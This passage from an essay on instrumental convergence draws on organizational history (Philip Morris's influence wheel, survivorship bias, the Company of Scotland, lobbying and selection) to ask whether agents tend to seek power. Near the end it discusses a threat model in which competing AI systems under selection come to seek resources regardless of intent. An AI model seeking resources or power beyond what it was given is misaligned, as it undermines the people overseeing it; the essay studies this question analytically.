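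Internal documents can show whether anyone reasoned about influence. The best-known example is Philip Morris's "influence wheel," which Bombardini and Trebbi take from a 2008 study by Tesler and Malone. That study drew on an archive of more than 7 million internal tobacco industry documents. The wheel places federal lobbying and campaign contributions alongside less direct methods such as public advocacy and grassroots campaigns, which shows that the company thought of them as different means to one end.

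Friedman would have been unimpressed by the wheel, since he compared asking businessmen about their decisions to asking people in their eighties why they have lived so long. This is a good objection to using the wheel to explain why Philip Morris prospered, because cigarettes are addictive and the company might have done very well with fewer lobbyists. It is a weaker objection to using the wheel as evidence of what the company was trying to do. A better reason for caution is that employees may have drawn it to impress their superiors or defend a budget. We also have these papers only because the industry was fighting lawsuits, and companies that considered a political campaign and decided against it have rarely had to open their files.

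### The organizations missing from the record

Survivorship bias is the mistake of drawing conclusions from the cases that lasted without counting those that didn't. Alchian illustrated this with an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second for eight hours a day. Each pair stops when the player who won the first toss has lost her lead. After ten years, about a hundred pairs will still be playing, and if they leave the game to their heirs, about a dozen will still be playing after a thousand years. A company that has lasted a century may therefore owe its survival to luck, and we can't judge whether it does until we know how many companies started when it did.

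Most of the organizations that people cite as evidence of instrumental convergence are long-lived or very powerful. Historians write about the medieval Church, the Jesuits and the East India Company because they gained a great deal of power. Other organizations sought power and failed. The Company of Scotland, chartered in 1695, tried to found a trading colony on the isthmus of Panama. Most of the colonists died, Spain took the settlement, and the company was dissolved in 1707.

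Survivorship bias can make seeking power look more useful than it is. Suppose 100 trading companies each try to seize a port, and 90 are ruined while 10 become rich. A historian who studies only the 10 richest companies will find that all of them seized ports, and could wrongly conclude that seizing a port is a good way to get rich.

Selection can also make power seeking look more common than it is, because organizations that stayed small and did their work quietly leave fewer records. This bias is smaller in studies of whole populations, such as the counts of lobbying among all listed companies or nonprofit universities, which found that most organizations did not lobby in their own names.

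### What each explanation means for instrumental convergence

If a hospital's directors consider how to treat more patients, conclude that they need a change in the law, and hire a lobbyist to get it, they have reasoned from a final goal to a convergent subgoal. The thesis predicts that capable agents will reason this way, so evidence of deliberate strategy supports it directly. The example counts as support only if the directors are pursuing the hospital's mission rather than their own salaries.

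Where resources and allies help organizations survive, selection will make organizations that have them more common, whatever anyone intended. This supports a claim about populations under competition, but tells us little about what a single agent without competitors would do. It also doesn't show that the subgoal of acquiring resources and allies helps an organization achieve its mission, only that it helps the organization survive.

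Imitation alone supports neither claim, because organizations that copy one another would copy useless practices too. But if the first universities with lobbyists had worked out what lobbying would bring them, their decision is evidence, even if the decisions of the universities that copied them are not.

Selection and strategy can also operate together. *A Tale of Two Classics* explains that sunflowers turn toward the sun because selection favored plants that did, but that each plant also has a physical mechanism that turns it. In organizations, the mechanism could be planning, if those whose leaders think ahead last longer, so evidence of selection does not rule out deliberate strategy.

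Some people who worry about AI think selection alone can lead to power-seeking. Bacteria and plants spread until they run out of resources or something stops them, and kings who didn't expand often lost their land to kings who did. On this view, if many AI systems compete, and people keep and copy the ones that gain the most resources, later systems will tend to seek resources whether or not they reason their way to wanting power.

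The argument is sound but incomplete, because selection favors whatever works in a particular environment, which is often not power. Among newspapers, breweries and auditors, large firms compete for mainstream customers and drive one another out of business, while small specialists become safer by serving people the large firms neglect. Selection can also favor organizations that don't change or that were lucky, and it can even preserve weak ones. The sociologist William Barnett found that large organizations could survive without being strong competitors, apparently because their position protected them, while small ones had to compete well to survive.

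States fit the argument better than most organizations, because strong states can seize what weak ones have. San Marino, though, turned down Napoleon's offer of more territory in 1797 and has outlasted his empire by two centuries. But San Marino is also a hand-picked survivor, and many other small states that wanted only to be left alone have vanished.
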